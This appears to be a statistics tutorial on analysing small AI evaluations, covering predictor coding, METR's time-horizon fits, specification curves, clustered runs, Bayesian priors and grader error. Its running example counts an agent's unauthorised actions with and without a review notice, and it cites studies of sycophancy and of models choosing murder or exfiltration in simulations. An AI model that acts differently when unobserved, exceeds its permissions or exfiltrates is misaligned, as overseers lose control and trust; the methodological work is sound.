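An analyst can enter task length as a number instead of a category. Changing the unit then changes the odds ratio but not the fit. For the four task lengths, the odds ratio is 1.03 per minute, 1.31 per ten minutes or 5.0 per hour. The first looks negligible only because a minute is a small step.

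Taking the logarithm of the length changes the model. With minutes as the predictor, going from 10 to 20 minutes has the same effect on the log-odds as going from 70 to 80. With the logarithm, each doubling has the same effect, so going from 10 to 20 matters as much as going from 40 to 80.

| Task length | Observed rate | Fitted with minutes | Fitted with doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10% | 14% | 10% |
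| 20 minutes | 20% | 18% | 19% |
| 40 minutes | 30% | 27% | 32% |
| 80 minutes | 50% | 52% | 49% |
| 160 minutes | not tested | 90% | 66% |

The log-likelihoods of the two models differ by only 0.11, so we can't tell from 40 runs which is better. But for a 160-minute task, they predict failure rates of 90% and 66%. Evaluators have to choose the scale using what they know about the tasks, and the choice matters most for claims beyond the range tested.

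Coding ordered levels as numbers uses fewer parameters, which helps when there are only 11 failures. One slope per doubling replaces three odds ratios, and the p-value falls from 0.22 to 0.035 on the same data. The test has more power because it tests only for a steady trend. The four-category model fits barely better (the statistic rises by 0.03 for two more parameters), but with ten runs per level, this comparison could detect only a large departure from a trend.

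A significant trend also doesn't show that each step has the same effect. Gringras ranked four set-ups by complexity: direct prompting, the ReAct scaffold, a scaffold in which a critic reviews the first answer, and map-reduce. The trend was highly significant (z = −14.9), but the shares of safe responses were 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%, so almost all of the decline came at the last step. Gringras reports this threshold shape alongside the test. "Safety declines with complexity" would have described these four numbers poorly, and a study with only a few dozen outcomes couldn't have shown that the description was wrong.

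### Cut-points and merged levels

Analysts often split a numeric predictor into "low" and "high" because two groups are easy to explain. Splitting the task lengths between 20 and 40 minutes gives 3 failures in 20 short tasks and 8 in 20 long ones. These counts happen to match those for review, so the odds ratio is again 3.78 and the likelihood-ratio p-value is again 0.07.

The split assumes that 10-minute and 20-minute tasks are equally risky, and that the risk jumps somewhere between 20 and 40 minutes. If the risk actually follows a modest trend per doubling of task length, the split also discards 20% of the information in these four levels, equivalent to dropping 8 of the 40 runs. For a predictor with a bell-shaped distribution, a split at the median discards 36%, equivalent to dropping about 14 runs.

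| Coding of task length | What the odds ratio compares | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four categories | 80 minutes with 10 | 9.0 | 0.22 |
| Number of doublings | each doubling | 2.04 | 0.035 |
| Minutes | each extra 10 minutes | 1.31 | 0.040 |
| Split after 20 minutes | long tasks with short | 3.78 | 0.07 |

An evaluator could report "no significant effect of task length" or "risk doubles with each doubling of task length" from the same 40 runs, depending on how they code task length. The trend per doubling is the best of these codings for an ordered predictor when there are few failures, provided the evaluator chose it before seeing the results.

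Searching for the cut that gives the smallest p-value is worse than choosing a poor cut in advance. The four lengths allow three cuts. If length had no effect, each cut alone would give a false alarm about 5% of the time, but the best of the three would do so about 12% of the time. With a continuous predictor, an analyst who tries every cut between the 10th and 90th percentiles and keeps the best has a false-alarm rate of about 49%, according to a large-sample formula that Miller and Siegmund published in 1982. The rate is somewhat lower with a few dozen trials, but still far above 5%. The odds ratio at the chosen cut is also too large on average, for the same reason that significant estimates are.

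Merging two levels of a category is sensible when they mean nearly the same thing and one is almost empty. Merging them because their failure rates came out alike has the same problem as searching for a cut-point, since both use the outcomes to choose the coding.

Merging levels of a predictor can hide a reversal in the trend, even when the merger is reasonable. Gringras counted how many kinds of personal detail, such as a user's politics or values, a model carried into its sub-questions under map-reduce. The share of sycophantic answers was 60.3% with none, 70.8% with one and 85.3% with two or more, and a regression that treated the count as a number gave an odds ratio of 1.67 per kind. The rate was lower with three kinds than with two, but the merged top level hides this. Gringras mentions the reversal and labels the analysis exploratory.

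### Moving the line between a pass and a failure

The outcome is also coded. In the 40-run example, a failure is a completed unauthorised action. Suppose the transcripts also show which actions did damage, and in which runs the model prepared an action but stopped before completing it.

| What counts as a failure | Unreviewed | Reviewed | Odds ratio | Risk difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
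| Action that did damage | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 6.3 | 20 |
| Any completed action | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3.8 | 25 |
| Completed or prepared action | 11 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 2.3 | 20 |

The odds ratio falls by almost two thirds as the definition widens, while the risk difference barely changes. An ordinal logistic regression would use all the grades of severity at once, on the assumption that the odds ratio is the same at every threshold. This makes better use of a small number of trials than choosing a single threshold, but the assumption is hard to check with so few trials.

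Evaluators must also choose how to score unreadable answers. Gringras counted a multiple-choice response as unsafe if the software could not extract an answer from it, and also reported results without those responses. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6's measured safety fell by 14.7 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe and by 10.7 when they were excluded. For Gemini 3 Pro under ReAct, the direction of the effect depended on the scoring rule: measured safety fell by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe and rose by 0.6 when they were excluded. Counting them as unsafe suits someone who needs a working system, while excluding them better measures the model's choices when it gives a readable answer. Reporting both results, as Gringras does, shows how much of an effect is a formatting problem.

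### METR's time-horizon model

The best-documented case of these choices comes from a measure of ability, not of unsafe behaviour. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. A success counts as 1 here, and the single predictor is the logarithm of how long the task takes a person. In a note from March 2026, METR gives the equation and tests how far the results depend on it:

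p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is ordinary logistic regression with an intercept of β log h and a slope of −β on log t. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

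The data came from about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each model typically attempted each task eight times. METR weighted each task by one over the square root of its family's size to stop large families from dominating. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These two horizons imply a β of about 0.6, so each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by about a third.

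Until 3 March 2026, the fitting program also contained a mistake. It maximised ten times the weighted log-likelihood minus β², and the β² penalty made every curve too shallow by pulling its slope towards zero. A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks, so its 50% point lies near the long end of the data, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The penalty therefore lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. It also made all models' 80% horizons too short. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

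A penalty on a slope also depends on the predictor's unit. If METR had measured time in doublings instead of natural logarithms, each β would have been 0.69 times as large for the same curve, and its penalty about half as large.

### Other curves, other task lengths, fewer tasks

Even without the penalty, the two-parameter curve is sensitive to models' occasional failures on very easy tasks, where it predicts success almost every time. A failure at a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure at 50%, so such failures flatten the whole fitted curve. METR demonstrated this by editing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the edited record was strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

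METR then tried about ten other ways to fit the data. One gave all models the same slope, another capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, and several dropped the logistic curve. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the fits, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest. The shared slope predicted best, which suggests that even 230 tasks are too few to estimate a separate slope for each model well. An evaluator with 40 runs has even more reason to be cautious about adding a parameter.

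The task lengths used as the predictor also contain error. Some are averages of a few people's completion times, and others are researchers' estimates. METR judged that 80% of individual completion times fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. The longest recorded lengths are therefore probably overestimates, which lengthens the horizons of the best models.

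To estimate this effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizon grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. That lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. Capping all lengths at 8 hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

The largest single shift came from leaving out the 34 public tasks among the 228. This moved the 50% horizon by 5% to 10% for most models, but cut it by 40% for Opus 4.6, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few tasks in RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts, while the previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in 0% to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR took the shift as an illustration of how much a few tasks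 can change the result, which seems right.

All these alternatives fall inside the published interval, mainly because it is very wide. Lee (2026) gives it as 5 to 66 hours in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

### The critics, and what METR changed

METR's critics focus on the shortage of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that frontier models' horizons in 2025 lay between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks in the original data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its horizon was 59 minutes. Its failure on every task lasting two to four hours pulled the whole curve down, and the critique counts only six such tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests.

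The same critic's suspicion that the logistic curve produced the exponential growth in horizons has not held up. A METR employee replied with a different curve that gave the same trend, and another commenter found a similar trend, with somewhat wider intervals, using a method that uses only tasks near the 50% point. The intervals widened because the logistic curve also uses results on very short and very long tasks to locate that point. Those results make the estimate more precise if the curve's shape is right, but they can mislead if it is wrong.

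In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to replace the straight line in log time with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for an AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold. The flexible curve also predicted held-out results better, which is strong evidence that a tenfold gain doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale.

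Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes a Bayesian model that gives each task its own difficulty. It estimates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon on a randomly chosen task at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of about 15 minutes. But a statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons for recent AI systems that were about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspects that tasks without measured human times caused the difference between the two models, and says only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured times. Estimates of 80% horizons will remain unreliable until more people complete the long tasks.

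The original critic also fitted four growth curves to the horizons, and all four matched the past equally well. The forecast date for a model to reach tasks that take 125 years had a 95% credible interval of mid-2031 to late 2033 with a straight line on the log scale, and mid-2028 to early 2032 with an accelerating curve. Release date is the predictor here, and its coding matters most for the forecast, as it did for the 160-minute task.

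The rate of growth is much more robust than any one horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole analysis, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, for example if METR gave its strongest people the hardest tasks, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that.

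By May 2026, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Its main response came in November, with a new suite that adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

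Adding longer tasks is better than fitting another curve, because it provides data in the range where the curve was extrapolated. Open-ended tasks again require a choice of pass mark. AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful. If the pass mark were usefulness, every trial would count as a failure and the slope could not be estimated.

### Specification curves

METR's note varies one choice at a time, but an analyst can vary several together with a specification curve. The analyst lists the defensible options for each choice, refits the model under every combination, and plots the estimates in order of size. Readers can then see whether a result depends on one convenient combination.

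Gringras's main curve has 18 specifications, which combine three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two rules for unreadable answers. The wider, exploratory curve varies nine choices and has 384 specifications, 256 of which include map-reduce.

| Result for map-reduce | Main curve | Exploratory curve |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 18 | 256 |
| Median odds ratio of a safe response | 0.62 | 0.76 |
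| Middle half of the odds ratios | 0.56 to 0.66 | 0.59 to 0.87 |
| Significantly less safe | 18 (100%) | 233 (91%) |

The finding that map-reduce lowers measured safety clearly doesn't depend on how Gringras analysed the data, but the direction of the effect for the scaffold with a critic does. In the main analysis, that scaffold made models very slightly less safe, with an odds ratio of 0.95, while 74.2% of specifications in the exploratory curve showed a significant improvement in safety.

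A specification curve can't reveal a problem that all its specifications share. Map-reduce had removed the answer options, and no specification in the main curve could restore them, so Gringras needed a new experiment. With the options restored, Opus 4.6 gave 186 safe answers out of 200, compared with 157 under ordinary map-reduce and 189 with direct prompting. Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss in safe answers for four models and none of it for Llama 4. Much of the effect that survived all 18 specifications therefore came from the question format.

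A specification curve also depends on which analysis choices its author decides to vary. Gringras identified 29 choices in advance, and the main curve varies three of them. The registered plan called for 1,000 to 2,000 specifications and 500 permutations, and the paper lists its two smaller curves as a departure from that plan. A permutation test shuffles the outcomes at random, reruns every specification, and counts how often chance alone produces a curve as one-sided as the observed one. Without this test, there is no p-value for the combined result that all 18 specifications were significant, as Gringras acknowledges.

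The choice of coding matters far more with a few dozen outcomes than with 60,112. The four codings of task length make a small specification curve. The last column shows what the p-values would have been if one 80-minute failure had been a pass.

| Coding of task length | p-value, 11 failures | p-value, 10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Four categories | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Number of doublings | 0.035 | 0.10 |
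| Minutes | 0.040 | 0.12 |
| Split after 20 minutes | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Longer tasks fail more often under all four codings, but the codings use the same 11 failures, so together they provide little more evidence than one analysis would. Changing one outcome shifts all four results in the same direction. Two of the four results are significant, but the share would be two of three if the analyst had left out the four-category model.

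Dropping scenarios or models is also much riskier with only 40 runs. When Gringras excluded one of six models, about 50,000 responses remained. Excluding the 80-minute tasks here would remove 5 of the 11 failures, and the estimate could change a lot by chance alone.

With only 11 failures, a specification curve is mainly useful for showing that a result depends on the coding. This is the case if the direction or rough size of an effect changes between reasonable codings. Agreement between codings doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having so few failures, and the interval to report is still the one from the coding chosen beforehand.

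## Repeated runs, shared scenarios and grading errors

The 40 runs in the example used only eight scenarios. The evaluator wrote four for each condition and ran the agent five times on each scenario, with these results.

| Condition | Failures in the five runs of each scenario | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed (scenarios A to D) | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 8 of 20 |
| Reviewed (scenarios E to H) | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 3 of 20 |

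Seven of the eight unreviewed failures came from scenarios A and B. All the intervals so far for this example were calculated as if the 40 runs were independent, but a fifth run of scenario A adds much less information than a first run of a new scenario would. Statisticians call a group of related trials, such as the five runs of scenario A, a cluster.

### What the repeats are worth

The intraclass correlation measures how alike the trials in a cluster are:

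ρ = B / (B + W)

Here B is the variance of the true failure rate between scenarios, and W is the variance between runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0, every scenario has the same true failure rate and the 40 runs are independent. If ρ is 1, a scenario gives the same result every time, so the 40 runs provide only as much information as eight independent runs.

In the example, W is 0.15. The scenario averages within a condition have a variance of 0.085, but averages of five runs would differ somewhat by chance even if every scenario were equally hard. Chance accounts for 0.15/5, or 0.03, of that variance. This leaves 0.055 for B, so ρ is 0.055/0.205, or 0.27. The calculation must compare scenarios within a condition, because otherwise any effect of review would count as a difference between scenarios. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns about the same mistake with tasks, because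 pooling them can give a correlation higher than that of any single task.

With m runs per scenario, each run is correlated with m − 1 others, and this multiplies the variance of an average by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five runs per scenario and an illustrative intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the 40 runs provide as much information as about 18 independent runs (40/2.2). The standard error of the log odds ratio rises from 0.775 to 0.775 × √2.2 = 1.15.

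| Correlation ρ | Independent runs with the same information | 95% interval for the odds ratio | Relative probability of the observed counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.83 to 17.3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.63 to 23 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 18 | 0.40 to 36 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 0.27 to 52 | 0.6 |

The last column gives the likelihood of each correlation, with the failure rates held at 40% and 15%. The counts are only twice as probable at the most likely correlations as at a correlation of 0, so eight scenarios are too few to tell whether the interval in the first row or the third is right.

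Measurements from other agent evaluations suggest 0.3 is on the low side. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran most agents 64 times on each question of two benchmarks, GAIA (tool use and reasoning) and FRAMES (finding and combining facts from several documents). The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest questions, which it answered correctly only 6.6% of the time. At a correlation of 0.77, the 40 runs would be worth about 10 independent runs.

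Mustahsan and colleagues describe a correlation above 0.75 as good because it means the agent behaves consistently. But it also means that an evaluator who ran everything five times wasted most of the repeats. Their formula also leaves out the subtraction above. This omission hardly matters with 64 runs per question, but here it would raise the result from 0.27 to 0.36.

### Running each scenario under both conditions

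The comparison is so unreliable because all five runs of a scenario are in the same condition. If scenario A is hard, it raises only the unreviewed failure rate. If the evaluator had instead run each of four scenarios five times with the review sentence and five times without, most of a hard scenario's influence would cancel in the comparison, as with the paired single runs earlier.

The design effect becomes roughly 1 − ρ, or 0.7, so the same 40 runs give as much information about the difference as about 57 independent runs. The interval for the odds ratio narrows to roughly 1 to 14. This requires no extra runs and fewer scenarios.

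The cancellation works only if review has a similar effect in every scenario. If review has a large effect in one scenario and none in another, that variation stays in the comparison, and four scenarios are too few to average it out. Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with 14 language models in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*. Across 1,272 conversations about cancer treatments, responses were unsafe in 5.1% of those where the user agreed with the medical evidence and 14.4% of those where the user contradicted it.

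The odds ratio was 3.14, with an interval of 2.07 to 4.78. When the analysis accounted for similarity between conversations with the same model, the odds ratio barely changed, to 3.04, but the interval widened to 1.32 to 7.01. The standard error doubled, as it would with a quarter as many conversations. Differences in overall safety between models should largely have cancelled out, because every model faced both kinds of user. The interval probably widened because framing affected some models much more than others. The safest model gave an unsafe response in 0.8% of conversations, which leaves little room for an effect, and the least safe did so in 36.8%.

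### These scenarios, or scenarios like them

Whether repeats are wasted depends on whether the evaluator wants to know about these scenarios or about others like them, the distinction that NIST draws. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full NIST report, call the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. For an average over n scenarios with m runs each, the variances are

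these scenarios: W/(nm)

scenarios like these: B/n + W/(nm)

More runs of the same scenarios shrink only W/(nm), so the evaluator can shrink B/n only by adding scenarios. The table applies these formulas to the unreviewed failure rate of 40%, with a correlation of 0.3.

| Design for one condition | Runs | Standard error, these scenarios (points) | Standard error, scenarios like these (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
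| 4 scenarios, 5 runs each | 20 | 9.2 | 16.2 |
| 4 scenarios, 50 runs each | 200 | 2.9 | 13.7 |
| 20 scenarios, 1 run each | 20 | 9.2 | 11.0 |
| 200 scenarios, 1 run each | 200 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

Running the same four scenarios ten times as often barely reduces the second standard error. Spreading the original 20 runs over 20 scenarios reduces it more. The usual formula treats the runs as independent and gives a standard error of 11.0 points for the original design. This is too large for the first target and much too small for the second.

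Mustahsan and colleagues also advise adding items before repeats. They calculate that running 100 items 4 times each gives a 68% lower standard error than running 10 items 40 times each, if B is five times W. That ratio implies a correlation of 0.83, higher than any they measured, but at 0.3 the reduction is still 61%. However, they recommend an interval formula that treats all runs as independent, which contradicts their own equation for the variance.

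Repeats are needed to separate B from W. NIST compares two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On judging whether arguments were valid, the questions were closer in difficulty and the models were less consistent. An evaluator who expects the second pattern gets more from repeats. Two or three runs per scenario are usually a sensible compromise for a small safety evaluation.

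### Adjusting the analysis afterwards

The simplest correction is to reduce each scenario to its failure rate and analyse eight numbers instead of 40. The unreviewed rates are 80%, 60%, 20% and 0%, and the reviewed ones are 40%, 20%, 0% and 0%. An ordinary t-test gives p = 0.27 and an interval for the difference of −25 to +75 points. Newcombe's interval, which assumes independent runs, is −3 to +48 points.

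If the evaluator randomly chose which four scenarios would mention review, an exact test is also possible. There are 70 ways to choose four scenarios from eight, and 26 of them split the 11 failures at least as unevenly as 8 to 3, so the p-value is 0.37. With four scenarios per condition, this test can't give a p-value below 2/70, or 0.029, however many times the evaluator runs each scenario.

Cluster-robust standard errors change the uncertainty of an ordinary logistic regression but not its estimates. For each scenario, the method adds up the differences between the outcomes and the condition's average failure rate, then squares the total. At a rate of 40%, five runs would have 2 failures on average, so the totals for the four scenarios in the unreviewed condition are 2, 1, −1 and −2. If runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome, the squared totals are large and the standard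 error grows.

With few clusters, the method understates the uncertainty. The 40% average is calculated from the four scenarios themselves, so their totals lie closer to it than to the true rate, and the sum of squares is on average only three quarters of what it should be. In the example, the uncorrected interval for the odds ratio is 0.62 to 23. Multiplying the variance by 4/3 and replacing 1.96 with the t-distribution's multiplier of 2.45 for six degrees of freedom widens it to 0.28 to 52. The method would fail completely if every unreviewed scenario had failed exactly 2 runs in 5, because all four totals, and therefore the standard error of the 40% rate, would be zero.

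Generalised estimating equations (GEE) work similarly, but they also assume a pattern of correlation within clusters and use it to weight the trials. Kouzy and colleagues used GEE. The standard errors are again cluster-robust, so the estimates remain valid in large samples even if the assumed pattern is wrong, but they have the same weakness when there are few clusters. When every scenario has the same number of runs, as here, GEE gives the same odds ratio and standard error as the cluster-robust method. Having few clusters is less of a problem with fourteen models than with eight scenarios, but fourteen is still few enough to need a small-sample correction.

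A mixed model puts the differences between scenarios into the equation itself:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x + uⱼ

Each scenario j has its own shift uⱼ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The software estimates τ along with b₀ and b₁. The slope b₁ describes the effect within a scenario, so its odds ratio is usually further from 1 than the pooled odds ratio. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses this kind of model, with a separate shift for each prompt, to account for repeated runs.

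Keller and colleagues found that mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, provided the model's assumptions held. Their estimates drew on 22 language models and three benchmarks. With only eight scenarios, maximum likelihood tends to underestimate τ and often puts it at exactly zero. When that happens, the software reports the ordinary logistic regression, with its narrow interval, but labels it a mixed model. Anyone reading such output should check the estimate of τ before the odds ratio.

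### A simulation with clustered questions

Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered standard errors on small simulated evaluations. They drew an overall success rate uniformly, drew a separate rate for each cluster around that overall rate, and generated passes and fails from the cluster rates. The spread of the cluster rates was also random. By their formula, the median intraclass correlation was 0.59, which is high but within the range that Mustahsan and colleagues measured.

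Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters had correct coverage at every sample size. Intervals based on ordinary or clustered standard errors had incorrect coverage in small samples. Methods that ignored the clusters, including the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, also had incorrect coverage. The Bayesian method draws 10,000 combinations of overall rate and scatter from the prior, weights each by the probability of the observed counts under that combination, and computes the interval from the weighted draws.

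The result for clustered standard errors is convincing and agrees with the arithmetic above. The result for the Bayesian model is less convincing, because the simulated data again came from the model's own prior. The t-test on scenario averages is a readily available frequentist method for such data, though Bowyer and colleagues say they know of none, and it would have been a fairer comparison than the uncorrected formula.

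### HiBayES and the role of the prior

HiBayES, the AISI software, fits Bayesian hierarchical models. These have the same structure as a mixed model, plus a prior on τ, and they estimate each group's rate by partial pooling. A scenario's estimate is a compromise between its own result and the average of all scenarios, and on the log-odds scale its own result gets a weight of approximately

w = τ² / (τ² + v)

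where v is the sampling variance of the scenario's log-odds. For five runs at a failure rate near 40%, v is about 0.83. A small τ means that scenarios are nearly alike, so the estimate moves almost all the way to the average.

Luettgau and colleagues say this keeps estimates stable with fewer than 20 data points. Their example of a "low data regime" has 10 runs per task and model, but it covers 165 tasks and 11,650 runs in total. That is enough tasks to estimate from the data how much tasks differ, whereas with only 20 runs in all, the estimate would depend mostly on the prior.

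HiBayES's worked examples use half-normal priors (the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero) with scales of 0.1, 0.5 or 1, depending on the level of the model. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, used a much wider half-t prior, with a scale of 2.5, for the same kind of quantity. The table applies each prior to scenario A, which failed 4 of its 5 runs when the average for its condition was 40%. A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a τ of roughly 1.5.

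| Prior on τ | Prior probability that τ exceeds 1.5 | Estimate for scenario A if τ equals the prior's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | practically zero | 41% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.3% | 50% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 13% | 64% |
| Half-t, scale 2.5 | 59% | 76% |

With a prior scale of 0.1, the software would report a very stable estimate of about 41% for a scenario that failed four times out of five. HiBayES uses that scale for differences between domains such as coding and reasoning, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% and 84%. It had thousands of answers, which were enough to outweigh the prior, but twenty would not have been.

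For its agent example, HiBayES also allows for variation with a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate. The prior median for the correlation is 0.13 in this model and 0.59 in Bowyer and colleagues' clustered model. Both priors are published defaults for analysing small AI evaluations. If the true correlation were 0.13, the interval for the example's odds ratio would be about 0.6 to 24, and if it were 0.59, the interval would be about 0.2 to 61. The observed counts would pull both medians only weakly towards 0.2, the correlation at which those counts are most probable.

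So the claim about 20 data points is true in that the software returns a finite, sensible-looking answer. But much of the answer's precision comes from the prior on τ, so an evaluator with a handful of scenarios should rerun the model with a prior several times wider. A well-supported prior from earlier evaluations of similar scenarios would be much better than any default.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) found that pooling helped with extrapolation, and that 30 tasks were enough to support it. It estimated the distribution of success rates across tasks from five trials per task, then predicted measures of repeated success over 60 trials. On a set of 30 tasks, pooling cut the average error from 12.9 points to 4.8. But for measures that needed no more trials than the evaluator already had, the simple method had the smaller error on that set, at 0.8 points against 1.5 on one measure.

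In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues treat two models' performance as equivalent if one model's credible interval lies wholly inside the other's. This rule is unreliable when one model has few runs. Suppose one model fails 2 of 5 runs and another fails 120 of 200. With a uniform prior, the first interval is 12% to 78% and the second is 53% to 67%, so the rule would declare failure rates of 40% and 60% equivalent, even though five runs are too few to tell whether the models differ.

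### When the grader is wrong

All of this assumes that each 1 is a real failure. Graders make mistakes, whether they are people or language models, and the mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the grader catches, and f the share of passes that it wrongly marks as failures. The recorded failure rate is

q = sp + f(1 − p)

If an agent's true failure rate is 1%, a grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of passes will record a failure rate of about 5.9% (0.9% from real failures and 4.95% from wrongly flagged passes). About 85% of the recorded failures are then false. Even if the agent never fails, this grader has an 87% chance of recording at least one failure in 40 runs.

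Solving for p gives a corrected rate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

This correction works only if the evaluator knows f accurately. Suppose humans checked 100 passing transcripts and the grader had flagged 5 of them. The Wilson interval for f is 2.2% to 11.2%, so even if q and s were known exactly, the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 4%.

When the grader makes the same errors in both conditions, it makes real effects look smaller. The recorded difference is (s − f) times the true one, so the grader above would shrink a true gap of 25 points to about 21. Risk ratios shrink far more when failures are rare. True rates of 1% and 2.67% would be recorded as 5.9% and 7.3%, reducing the risk ratio from 2.67 to 1.24.

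Errors that differ between conditions can create an effect from nothing. If both conditions have the same true rate and the grader catches the same share of real failures in each, the recorded difference is

q₁ − q₀ = (f₁ − f₀)(1 − p)

Suppose the agent actually failed 3 runs in each condition, and the grader caught all six failures. In the reviewed runs, the agent often mentions that a human will check its work, which makes the grader more lenient, and it flags none of the 17 safe runs. In the unreviewed runs, which lack these remarks, the grader wrongly flags 5 of the 17 safe runs. The recorded result is 8 failures without the review sentence and 3 with it, as in the 40-run example, even though the sentence had no effect on the agent's actions. More runs would only make this false effect more statistically significant.

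This happened in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026), which compared training methods by how often the resulting models chose murder or exfiltration in simulated scenarios. A validation check found that an earlier grader, GPT-4.1, had flagged about twice as many murders as it should have, and that the excess differed between methods. The uneven excess distorted the risk ratios between methods, which a constant doubling would not have done. De la Fuente and Conmy regraded everything with a different pipeline, which doesn't report a rate if any grading call fails, so a missing grade can't be counted as a safe run.

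The same study found a second problem that better grading would not solve. An 8.3-point gap between two methods fell to 0.2 points when they were measured together. Runs from one session also form a cluster, so testing each condition in its own session mixes differences between sessions with differences between conditions. Interleaving the conditions within each session avoids this and requires no extra runs.

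### Correcting a language-model judge

Researchers usually check an automated judge by comparing some of its grades with human ones and reporting Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Arawjo simulated what happens when researchers then test the judge's raw grades for a difference between conditions. For pass/fail data, a higher kappa lowers the risk of a false positive, but a strongly biased judge with a kappa of 0.81, conventionally "almost perfect", still produced false positives about 37% of the time instead of 5%. Kappa averages over all the trials, so it can't show whether the errors fall mostly in one condition.

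On five-point ratings, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. In an example from Arawjo, a panel of six language models scored 860 real student essays on four topics. The panel's agreement with trained human raters was 0.66, and its raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). The human raters scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The panel had marked one topic up by 0.15 points and another down by 0.06.

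Prediction-powered inference corrects for this. Humans grade a random subset, and the analyst uses the judge's errors there to adjust its result on everything. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = judge's rate on all trials + (human rate − judge's rate on the subset)

If the judge flags 22% of 1,000 trials, and flags 24 of a random 100 in which humans find 15 failures, its rate on that sample is 9 percentage points too high, so the corrected overall rate is 13%. The interval includes the uncertainty from having only 100 human grades. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its grades predict the human ones poorly. On the essays, the corrected test gave p = 0.31, and across 300 random selections of essays for human grading, its false positive rate was 5.0%.

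How much the judge adds depends on r, its correlation with human grades. With H human grades out of N trials in a condition, the corrected analysis is worth about

H / [1 − r²(1 − H/N)]

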